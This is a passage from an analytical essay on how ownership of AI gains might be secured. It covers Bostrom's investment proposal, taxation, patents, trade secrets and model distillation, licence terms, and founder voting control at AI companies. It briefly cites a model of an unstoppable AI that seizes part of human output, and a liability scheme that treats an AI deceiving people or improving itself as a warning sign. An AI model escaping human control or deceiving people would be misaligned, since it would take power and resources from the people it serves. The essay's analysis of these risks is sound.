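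The reply seems stronger to me than the analogy, since the elderly can vote and most workers expect to be old one day. Even so, people might not lose everything. In the economic model in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025), an unstoppable AI that cares nothing for humans still takes only part of what they produce, because taking more would leave less to take later. The worst outcome happens only if nobody can punish the AI, people cannot escape to a rival, and the AI doesn't care about the future. This is a reason to expect people to survive, but it doesn't show that their legal ownership would hold, because they would be keeping only what a stronger party found it profitable to leave them, not what property law entitled them to.

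An AI company's owners might be the last people to lose power in this way, since they would have the most capable AIs on their side for as long as those AIs obeyed them. Their security would then depend much more on their control of the AIs than on the courts.

In a discussion of the essay *On Owning Galaxies*, one participant argued that money and ownership might simply carry over through the AI transition. AI companies already train their models to follow written rules, which include obeying the law. If that continued to work, the people in charge during the transition would mostly be rich people with an interest in the existing order, and there would be little time to replace it. Another participant objected that new elites often overthrow old ones when technology changes. The first agreed that a small committee might end up running everything, but thought it could well keep money in use.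 Shareholders would then still be rich, though the committee would make the decisions.

### Whether early owners should keep the gains

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that Bostrom's proposal would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had made human extinction more likely. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion, to avoid encouraging another AI laboratory. By the time the proposal appeared, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

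Bostrom replied that profit and danger are only loosely linked throughout the economy, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating money from people who invested under the existing rules. He thought moral praise and blame might be a better response to what they had done. He also said higher taxes would fit his model, for example an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Only rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation.

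That leaves room for substantial redistribution. Suppose a holder's wealth grows 15% a year after existing taxes, with nothing spent, while everyone else's grows 5%. An extra 10% tax on all the holder's gains would cut the growth advantage from 10 points to 8.5. After 20 years, a 2% share of all wealth would have risen to about 10% instead of 13%. To stop the share from growing, the extra tax would have to take two-thirds of the gains. Bostrom doesn't say whether he would call that confiscatory, and he asks the host government to promise not to impose "special punitive taxes" on the company. A tax on trillion-dollar gains would formally apply to everyone, but it might only ever affect a few AI shareholders.

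Another participant in the discussion raised Hanson's proposal to charge companies for the danger they create. After certain kinds of harm involving AI, courts would award damages of (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed, such as the AI deceiving people or improving itself. If F were 2, three warning signs would multiply the bill by eight. Investors would know the rule beforehand, so Bostrom's objection to changing the rules afterwards wouldn't apply. But the proposal only reaches companies whose AI has done harm that a court can measure, so it would miss the people Dai complained about, who get rich by taking a risk that happens to turn out well.

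Bostrom presents open investment as a temporary arrangement, to be reconsidered when people have superintelligent advisers. One critic argued that by then the AGI company might be the most valuable organisation in history and able to block any change to its own structure. I think this is the most serious problem with the proposal, because every measure that makes seizure harder during the transition would also make the arrangement harder to revise later.

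### What secure title does for people who own little

Property law protects what people own, so it does the least for those who own the least, even if it keeps everyone else's shares safe. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that if AGI took most jobs, people who had saved little by then would be unable to support themselves.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with AI would give society less reason to care about people, and would make those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge. Today, workers can strike and governments need their taxes. Mowshowitz expects that once people without capital lost this leverage, anything they received would be a form of charity, from the state or from private donors.

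He also thinks the charity could be cheap, because in an economy rich enough for the question to arise, a very small tax would let everyone live well. Bostrom does a similar calculation for a future in which humans settle other galaxies. If one "slightly generous person" owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every human alive today could have ten solar systems. Bostrom lists reasons not to rely on this outcome. For example, the resources might not be available, and philanthropists might behave differently after such a transformation.

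For the nearer future, Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person under his model, but argues that they would have even less under an American national project or a private company. Governments, pension funds, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on behalf of people who can't afford them.

A fund that bought shares in AI companies for the poor would have to pay the market price. If other investors already expected AGI to be hugely profitable, the shares would be expensive, and the fund would earn no more on each dollar than anybody else. It would do better only if it bought before other investors understood how much the companies would be worth, or if someone gave it the shares.

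## Can patents, secrecy and licence terms protect an AI lead?

A company that is ahead in AI would most like to stop rivals from using whatever put it ahead, but copyright, which protects ordinary software, probably won't do that. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright generally covers neither a model's outputs nor its weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the weights are billions of numbers set by an automated training process. It also excludes methods of operation, which is roughly what a file of weights is. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but a rival can write its own.

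That leaves patents, trade secrets and contracts with customers.

### What a patent covers

A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making, using, selling or importing an invention in the country that granted it. The normal 20-year term starts when the inventor files the full application. A provisional application filed up to a year before can secure an earlier priority date without starting the term. A patent doesn't give its owner permission to use the invention, so someone who patents a better memory chip may still need a licence from the owner of the patent on the basic design.

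A rival who has never seen a patent and works out the same invention alone still infringes it. There is a narrow exception for businesses that were already using the invention at least a year before the filing.

In return for a patent, the applicant has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so a leader that patents a training method also discloses it to its rivals.

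To be patentable, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person in the field. In *Brenner v. Manson* (1966), the US Supreme Court refused a patent on a way of making a steroid that had no known use. A company therefore couldn't patent a million molecules just because its AI had worked out how to make them. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Court rejected claims to a whole class of antibodies because Amgen had described only 26 of them and left others to find the rest by trial and error.

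American courts also refuse patents on laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas. If an AI proved an important theorem, the AI's owner could not charge people for using the result. Under *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. The Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, used the same reasoning in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) to reject patents that only applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data.

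A real improvement in how a model trains or runs can still qualify for a patent. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has been encouraging such applications. Rogitz (2026), in *USPTO Updates Its SMED Guidance*, describes an April 2026 memo on how applicants can use sworn declarations to show that an invention is eligible. European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" but allows patents on their technical applications.

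### Could a leader patent whole industries?

A leader's most valuable patents might cover products its models discover, rather than AI itself. A patent on a drug, a battery material or a better transistor would keep rivals from making it even after their own models had become just as good. According to PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026), AI agents already work in drug discovery, chip design and materials research, and are starting to produce inventions faster than patent offices can define who owns them.

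Official fees would not stop a rich company from patenting on a large scale. At 2025 rates, a large company pays the USPTO about $14,500 to keep one patent in force for its full term, or roughly $1.4 billion for 100,000 patents. Lawyers, laboratory tests and foreign applications would cost much more.

A more serious obstacle is that every patent needs a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his AI system as the sole inventor on two applications, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit held that only a human being can be an inventor. The USPTO's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment. A person can patent an invention made with AI only if that person "conceived" it, meaning that they had a definite idea of the complete invention and not just a general goal or a research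 plan.

This guidance replaced a 2024 version that borrowed a test for whether several people had invented something jointly. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both versions rely on the same court decisions, and they attribute the change to a new administration that wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, treated the guidance as current in March 2026, and it still appears to be in force.

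Suppose a chemist gives an AI only a goal, to find a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the AI supplies one that works. It isn't clear whether reading the answer and understanding why it works would count as conceiving the molecule. The USPTO would probably never ask, because it presumes that applicants have named the right inventors. But years later, a rival accused of infringement could argue that the patent is invalid because no human conceived the invention. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, thinks people who value AI-assisted inventions should price in this uncertainty as a separate risk.

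Much depends on whether courts decide that understanding an AI's answer is enough to make a person the inventor. If it is, a thousand employees who each studied one invention every working day could put their names to about 250,000 a year, compared with the roughly 325,000 ordinary patents the USPTO grants each year to all applicants combined. If understanding is not enough, the discoveries the AI made with the least human help would have no valid inventor, and anyone could use them once they became public.

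European law is similar. In 2021 an appeal board of the European Patent Office (EPO) rejected Thaler's applications because an inventor must be a person with legal capacity, and the UK Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023. But the board also said it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a machine from naming themselves as the inventor, and the EPO doesn't check whether the named inventor is the right one. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court accepted an application that named Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted an AI to generate the invention.

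The rule against patenting obvious inventions could help whoever files first. Once every chemist has a powerful AI, courts may regard any molecule the AI would readily suggest as obvious. But they judge obviousness by what skilled people could do when the application was filed, so a leader's early patents could survive even though rivals who gain the same abilities a few years later could no longer get similar ones.

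### How far an owner can enforce a patent

American courts used to order patent infringers to stop almost automatically. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner seeking such an order, called an injunction, must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest. A company can often show this when the infringer is a competitor. A company that only collects licence fees usually can't, because it already accepts money for use of the invention. An AI leader with patents on thousands of drugs and materials would probably have to license many of them to other manufacturers, which would weaken its case for injunctions.

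Some officials and legislators want to make injunctions easier to get. The RESTORE Patent Rights Act, reintroduced in Congress in February 2025, would presume that a patent owner who wins an infringement case deserves an injunction unless the infringer proves otherwise. In June 2025 the Justice Department and the USPTO told a Texas court that even owners who make no products can suffer irreparable harm. The US International Trade Commission can already block infringing imports without applying the *eBay* test, which matters for chips because foreign factories make so many of them.

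Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the US government and the contractors it authorises may use any patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner cannot get an injunction and can only sue for reasonable compensation. If an AI company held the patent on a vital drug, for example, the government could have another manufacturer produce it for the army or public hospitals and argue about the price afterwards.

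Other governments can issue compulsory licences. Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, lets a country authorise others to use a patent, mainly to supply its own market, as long as the owner receives adequate payment. The applicant must normally try to negotiate a licence with the owner first, but the government can waive this in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. Governments may license semiconductor technology compulsorily only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anticompetitive conduct, so a leader's chip patents would be safer abroad than its drug patents. Governments have sometimes gone further, as when the United States seized German patents in the First World War or made AT&T license its existing patents under a 1956 antitrust decree.

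A company accused of infringement can also ask the USPTO to cancel a patent that should never have been granted. This usually costs much less than a trial. Quinn (2026), in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*, reports that panels of the office's judges again decide whether a challenge is strong enough to hear, starting on 16 November 2026. The USPTO's director, John Squires, had taken over those decisions a little more than a year earlier.

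The USPTO has refused to review some patents because of their age, reasoning that their owners have come to rely on them. Google argued that the office had no authority to do this, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Law360's *High Court Won't Hear Google's 'Settled Expectations' Case*. If the policy continues, an AI leader's early patents could become harder to challenge as they age.

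### Google's patent on the transformer

The transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, is a rough test of whether a patent can protect an AI lead. Google's researchers invented it in 2017, and Google received an American patent on it, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2020), in July 2020. The European Patent Office's record of the same invention dates the first provisional filing to 23 May 2017 and the full international application to 23 May 2018. The patent's 20-year term runs from the later date, so it should last until May 2038 if Google keeps paying the fees.

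Google does not appear to have sued anybody over its transformer patent, so the patent gave it no protection from OpenAI. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used a transformer, in 2022, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that it reached 100 million users in two months. Google had a working conversational AI in 2021 but did not release it. The paper blames this missed opportunity on Google's habit of publishing research without turning it into products.

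A gap in Google's original transformer patent can't fully explain the company's restraint. One participant in an online discussion, *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly*, thought that patent covered only transformers with both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. OpenAI's GPT models have only a decoder. But Google filed a separate application on decoder-only transformers, with Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) as the inventors, and Patent Leaderboard's *Etienne Pot* page lists it as US patent 12,354,005.

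Fear of retaliation probably does more to deter patent suits. Large technology companies own thousands of patents, so a company that sues a rival can expect a countersuit. Google also takes part in several schemes for sharing patents or promising not to sue, according to its *Patent Programs* page. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, according to Haynes Boone's *Blikshteyn in Bloomberg Law* (2024). OpenAI has few patents. The consultancy PatentVest read all 69 and found that they almost never cover the underlying science. Most protect product features, and a rival can often avoid such a patent by using another method.

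Google's restraint may not last. US law lets a patent owner recover damages for infringement in the six years before it sues, and delay alone does not defeat the claim. If Google sued in 2037, it could ask for royalties going back to 2031, although a defendant might argue that Google had led it to believe there would be no lawsuit.

A plaintiff with no products of its own need not fear a patent countersuit. In 2019 Singular, an inventor's company, sued Google, claiming that Google's AI chips infringed two of its patents. Google said its engineers had created the chips independently. The case reached trial in January 2024, and Google settled (Insurance Journal, 2024).

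*Should we expect a wave of AI patent cases?* (Robert, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has brought three patent suits against cloud companies since May, two against Microsoft and one against Amazon. One patent lawyer expects a wave of AI and data centre cases like the one that followed the dot-com boom. OpenAI faces a claim over five patents (Quinn, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*). A Texas company has sued Anthropic over patents on attention, the transformer's central technique (Law360, *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*). So far, patents have more visibly cost the leading AI companies money than protected them from each other.

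### How long secrecy lasts

A leader can keep its methods as trade secrets instead of publishing them. American law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection is free, has no time limit, needs no human inventor and covers mathematical or technical knowledge that nobody could patent, such as the recipe for a training run.

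Trade secret law protects information only against improper methods of getting it, such as theft, bribery, hacking or breaking a promise of confidentiality. Anyone may discover the same thing independently or work it out by examining a product they bought. The protection ends permanently once the information becomes generally known.

AI developers choose between patents and secrecy partly depending on what a rival could see. A drug company needs a patent because it must sell the molecule, which any competent laboratory can analyse. An AI company can sell access to a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. A patent on its training method would also be difficult to enforce, because it would be hard to prove that a rival was using the method.

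A leader's employees know a great deal about its methods, and California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't let employers ban people from working for a competitor. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through engineers who had left xAI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 15 June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one of the engineers, Xuechen Li, to take xAI's secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already revised its complaint once and may not do so again. The ruling leaves open whether anyone took secrets, but it means that a company suing the new employer needs plausible evidence that the employer knowingly obtained or used them.

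Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's models, a method called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic announced mainly technical remedies, such as better detection and stricter account checks.

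Trade secret law may not help much in such disputes. A model's answers aren't secret, because the company sends them to customers. Henderson and Lemley think it's unclear whether training another model on them counts as reverse engineering, which trade secret law expressly allows. A rival's use of fraudulent accounts could strengthen the company's claim, though. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using software to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote.

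### Whether licence terms bind

AI companies try to close this gap with contract terms, which commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to develop a competing model. Henderson and Lemley remark that the companies want to stop others from doing to them what they did to the websites they scraped for training data. When their article appeared in 2025, the companies had suspended some accounts for breaking the terms, but none had asked a court for damages or an injunction.

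A court would first have to find that the user had agreed to the terms. Courts generally enforce terms that a user must click to accept, and don't enforce terms hidden behind a link. They sometimes enforce terms presented in a notice beside a sign-in button. Most leading companies can easily meet this requirement, but open-weight models often reappear on other websites without their original terms, and people who download them there may never have agreed to anything.

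Even a valid contract between an AI company and its customer ordinarily wouldn't bind a rival that trained on answers the customer had posted online. The AI company could sue the customer, who may have no money. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a court rejected Meta's claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts, because the company could collect them without logging in or having an account subject to Meta's terms.

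A licence term that bans competition may also be hard to enforce. American companies can usually refuse to deal with a competitor, but courts are more suspicious of a company that deals only with customers who promise not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a court refused to enforce the copyright in some software because its licence barred the customer from developing competing software for 99 years. An AI company could sue for breach of contract instead, but federal copyright law can override state-law claims that would create something equivalent to copyright where Congress chose not to provide it. Appeals courts disagree about when this happens, so the outcome may depend on where the company sues.

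Henderson and Lemley would mostly welcome these terms being unenforceable, because the terms restrict competition and discourage honest research. They accept that companies would lose a way to stop harmful uses of their models, and would rather have legislators decide which uses to ban. Even if unenforceable, the terms may still frighten customers who can't afford to challenge them in court. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss voiding the most problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones.

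Mark McCabe, a lawyer who spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, is more worried about terms that let the vendor keep whatever its system learns from customers. In *Shadow Derivatives* (2026), he describes how several ordinary clauses combine to do this. The vendor sells a service instead of a product, defines the customer's "output" as only the text or image it receives, claims all improvements, reserves every right the contract doesn't mention, and bans customers from reconstructing the model.

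McCabe gives the example of a bank that licenses a fraud-detection system, which improves greatly as it learns from the bank's transactions and corrections. When the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved system to the bank's competitors, and the bank has to start again elsewhere. This kind of control doesn't expire, and it avoids the limits of trade secret law because the contract can forbid reverse engineering and doesn't depend on secrecy.

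*Shadow Derivatives* proposes that judges ask three questions about such contracts rather than strike them down automatically. Does the contract give the vendor exclusive control of something that intellectual property law leaves unowned? Could the customer see and value what it was giving up? Would enforcing the clause undermine the rule that copyright does not protect systems and methods? Defenders of these contracts say that large companies can look after themselves. McCabe replies that even sophisticated customers cannot inspect a model's internal changes, and that they negotiate prices but rarely negotiate rights to what the model learns.

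The argument fits specialised vendors, such as the one in the bank example, better than it fits the leading laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' content by default under their standard business terms. The clauses also matter less than McCabe suggests, because the vendor already has the improved weights on its own servers. Without the clauses, a customer might claim a share of the weights' value but still couldn't take the weights. The bank's contract also doesn't stop a rival vendor from learning about fraud from another bank. Such contracts could help a leader keep existing customers, but they would not stop competitors from catching up.

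### Which protection lasts longest

Of the three, patents are likely to protect a leader longest. Trade secrets can in theory last forever, but they stop being useful when a rival makes the same discovery, which is roughly when the lead ends. The short gaps between proprietary and open-weight models suggest that secrecy about AI methods often protects a lead for only months. Secrecy can work for much longer in manufacturing, where a rival may know how a machine works and still be unable to build one. Licence terms that forbid competition are weaker still, since they bind only customers and may not be enforceable even against them.

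A leader that filed a patent on a drug in 2030 could still stop rivals from making or selling it in 2049, long after their AI had caught up. The law may extend the patent by up to five years to make up for time lost to clinical trials. Patents work best for products that rivals can't easily design around, so the patents most likely to outlast an AI lead would cover the AI's inventions rather than the AI itself.

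A patent usually lasts twenty years. If a company's wealth grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else's for that long, its share of all wealth would rise several times over, although its patents would have to be extraordinarily profitable to support that advantage across everything it owned. The patents would then expire without any government having to act. To keep its gains, the company would have to invest the royalties in assets that don't expire, such as land or shares.

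## Can shares and voting rules keep control in a few hands?

Shares, unlike patents, don't expire. If a leading AI company's patents ran out in 2050, its shareholders would still own a company with factories, cash and newer inventions. They could keep their shares, sell them or leave them to their children.

A share doesn't guarantee its owner a payout from profits, because the directors can go for years without paying a dividend. Alphabet, Google's parent company, first paid one in 2024, twenty years after Google's shares started trading. Until then, shareholders could turn their shares into money only by selling them to other investors or back to the company.

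Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the managers, and most mergers and changes to the company's charter need shareholders' approval. A charter can give most of the votes to one group and most of the profits to another.

### How small a stake can control a company

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company's shares, each with *k* votes, and all other shares have one vote. The founder has a majority of the votes if kx > 1 − x, or x > 1/(k + 1). With one vote a share, the founder needs more than half the shares. With ten votes a share, a common ratio, the founder needs just over 1/11, or 9.1%. With 1,000 votes a share, the top class in Bostrom's illustration, the founder needs about 0.1%, which is about $1 billion of shares in a $1 trillion company.

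Extra votes matter most while a company is growing, because growing companies sell new shares, and each sale reduces the percentage that existing owners hold. Delaware law gives shareholders no automatic right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage.

Suppose a founder owns 60% of a company that raises money five times, each time issuing new shares equal to 15% of the enlarged company. The founder's stake falls to 51%, then 43%, 37%, 31% and finally 27%. With one vote per share, the founder loses the majority in the second round. If the founder's shares have ten votes each and all the others have one, the founder still has 78% of the votes after the fifth round and keeps a majority until the twelfth.

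A company can also issue shares with no votes. Google did this in 2014, which let it use shares to pay employees and buy other companies without weakening its founders' control.

### Who controls the leading AI companies

At four of the five companies below, founders hold more than half of the votes on most shareholder matters. At OpenAI, a foundation appoints the board.

| Company | Who has control | Their share of the equity | When the arrangement ends |
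|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, though a trust elects most directors | Roughly 10% | When fewer than three founders remain |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | About 42% (April 2026) | No time limit |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Less than 15% | No time limit |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Less than 13% | No time limit |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | About 26% (October 2025) | No time limit |

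Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, has separated votes from profits almost completely. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own holds a single Class F share, with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. The charter fixes that percentage, so new shares can't dilute it. Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners, have a claim on profits but normally no votes. Amazon and Google hold some of them, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

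The seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, which together make up roughly 10% of the company's 17 billion or so shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. If all seven gave away 98%, they would have a majority of the votes with about 0.2% of the shares.

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so any four of them can control those votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. But the founders can't choose most of the directors, because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board.

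Musk's control of SpaceX is more complete. His Class B shares have ten votes each, and SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) put his share of the votes at about 83.6% after the company's listing in June. In April he owned about 42% of the equity, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026).

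Class B shareholders also elect a majority of SpaceX's directors for as long as any Class B share exists. To choose most of the board, Musk therefore needs only more Class B shares than the other Class B owners, who have about 480 million. On those figures, he could sell down to roughly 4% of the company, rather than 9.1%, and still choose most of its directors.

Zuckerberg, Page and Brin also rely on ten-vote shares. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019, but together they can still outvote all other shareholders. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, however, give every share one vote.

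OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, while employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Special voting rights let the foundation appoint the board regardless of the size of its stake.

OpenAI then raised about $122 billion in a round that valued it at $852 billion. That would have reduced a 26% stake to about 22% if the holder didn't buy new shares. In June 2026 the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but it hadn't decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

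### How long founder control lasts, and what it costs

Founders usually can't sell their extra votes. At SpaceX, for example, Class B shares become ordinary shares when their owner transfers them. But control can sometimes pass to an heir. Facebook, now Meta, warned investors in its 2012 prospectus that if Zuckerberg died while he controlled the company, control might pass to a successor he had chosen.

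Families have used shares with extra votes to keep control of companies for decades. The Ford family has had 40% of the votes at Ford since the company listed its shares in 1956, although it now owns only about 2% of the equity. Sumner Redstone controlled the media companies Viacom and CBS into his nineties, with about 80% of the votes and a tenth of the equity, while people around him fought in court over whether he was mentally competent. His daughter took over, and the family kept control until it sold its stake in 2025.

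Redstone is one of the examples in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel. They accept that a founder's vision might justify extra votes when a company first lists. But the founder's skills may go out of date, heirs may lack them, and founders tend to sell shares over time, so they lose less money from bad decisions.

Founders may also keep control even when giving it up would make the company more valuable. Suppose ending a founder's extra votes would raise the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%. A founder with a tenth of the shares would gain $10 billion, but one with 0.2% would gain only $200 million. Control of a leading AI company could easily be worth more than $200 million to its founder.

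Giving founders extra votes doesn't seem to hurt investors at first. Lichtenberg reports data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, companies with unequal votes (dual-class companies) returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, while those with a single class of shares returned 2.4 points less. This doesn't prove that extra votes help, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand them.

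The economists Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. They found that dual-class companies were worth more when they listed, but that on average this premium disappeared after roughly six to nine years.

Some charters include a *sunset clause*, which ends the extra votes after a set time or event. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported that seven or more years after listing, dual-class companies without such clauses traded at a substantial discount to those with them. The clauses may not fully explain the discount, since founders who agree to a time limit may also run their companies differently.

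The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked SpaceX for one vote per share or, failing that, a sunset clause in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). The council wants extra votes to end within seven years of listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. The law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon have criticised fixed time limits as arbitrary and point out that a founder whose control is about to expire may act badly to avoid losing it, for example by selling the company early.

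The time limit matters more for lasting control than the discount does. A lower share price would make a founder somewhat poorer but leave their votes intact, whereas a seven-year limit would have ended the Anthropic founders' voting majority in 2033. Investors have not managed to make such limits standard, and unequal votes are becoming more common. According to Ritter's data, 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

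### Whether outside shareholders can sue

Someone who controls a company can use their votes to enrich themselves, for example by making the company overpay for another business they own. The usual remedy is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

Even a shareholder with a small stake can sue. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged a pay package for Musk that was potentially worth about $56 billion. A Delaware judge cancelled the package in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025.

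Shareholders have also stopped founders from locking in their voting control. In 2016 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his wealth without losing control. Investors sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, just before trial. The Anthropic founders' arrangement has a similar effect, but Anthropic disclosed it before the public bought any shares, so a lawsuit against it would be much harder to win.

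In March 2025, Delaware made it harder to sue controlling shareholders. Before then, if a company wanted courts to defer to a deal with its controller, it generally needed approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Either is now enough, unless the controller is buying out the public shareholders. The amendments also reduced the range of internal documents that shareholders can demand when deciding whether to sue.

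Texas went further in 2025 with Senate Bill 29, which lets companies bar derivative suits by anyone who owns less than a set percentage of the shares, up to 3%, according to The Texas Lawbook. SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, set its threshold at 3%. Fortune (2026) calculated that, at the value investors expected before the listing, a shareholder would need at least $45 billion of shares to sue, and that Musk was probably the only person who had that much.

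SpaceX's proposed bylaws would also send nearly all shareholder disputes to a Texas business court or, failing that, to private arbitration. They would bar shareholders from suing as a group. The council objected to these terms and to a charter provision that leaves Musk free to compete with SpaceX. Musk's other companies do a lot of business with SpaceX, so its outside shareholders have more reason than most to want access to a court.

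Anthropic's shareholders can sue more easily on one issue. Because Anthropic is a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, investors who together own $2 million of its shares can sue if they think the directors have failed to weigh its public purpose properly. Even a successful suit would leave the founders with the same votes. Lawsuits can stop a controller from taking other people's money, but they rarely change who is in control.

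### Gains made before the public can buy

Many people could not buy shares in the leading AI companies during their fastest growth. American securities rules have long limited most sales of private companies' shares to professional investors and people with high incomes or more than $1 million in assets besides their home. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel.

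Trammell and Patel attribute the increase mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A company can't prove to the public how good its technology is without revealing details that competitors could use. A large investor can examine the company privately and will therefore pay more for its shares than cautious small investors would. Trammell and Patel expect the increase to continue as technology advances, although AI could also make such companies easier to value.

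Anthropic shows how much growth can happen before a listing. In mid-2025 it was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion, and by late May 2026 its valuation had reached $965 billion (Ruwitch, 2026). Some of that increase was new money from investors, so the return on each share was smaller than the nearly sixfold rise in valuation. The public could not buy shares until November, when the first trades briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

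Investors who received shares in the offering paid $83, but trading opened at $111.50. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. The offering raised $81.3 billion for roughly 6% of the company, so small investors could get only about 1% of the company at $83.

People can own part of a private company indirectly, through shares in a listed company that has invested in it. Anyone with an index fund that held Microsoft owned a little of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic long before it listed. Trammell and Patel think this makes up for only part of the public's exclusion from private companies. Indirect ownership also does little for poorer households, which own hardly any listed shares.

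Trammell and Patel expect listings to become less attractive if wealth becomes extremely concentrated, because companies would gain little from reaching everyone else's savings. So far, the 2026 listings suggest the opposite. SpaceX raised a record $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised more five months later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Building AI is expensive enough that even very rich owners have wanted the public's money. A company whose AI earned enough to pay for its own expansion would have less reason to sell shares.

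## Can long-term contracts shut rivals out?

Much of the money that AI companies raise goes on computing power, which they often commit to buying before it exists. A leader could secure other scarce inputs in the same way, by ordering most of a factory's future chips, renting data centres before construction starts, or buying a power station's electricity for the next twenty years. A rival that later built an equally good model might have too little hardware or electricity to run it for many customers.

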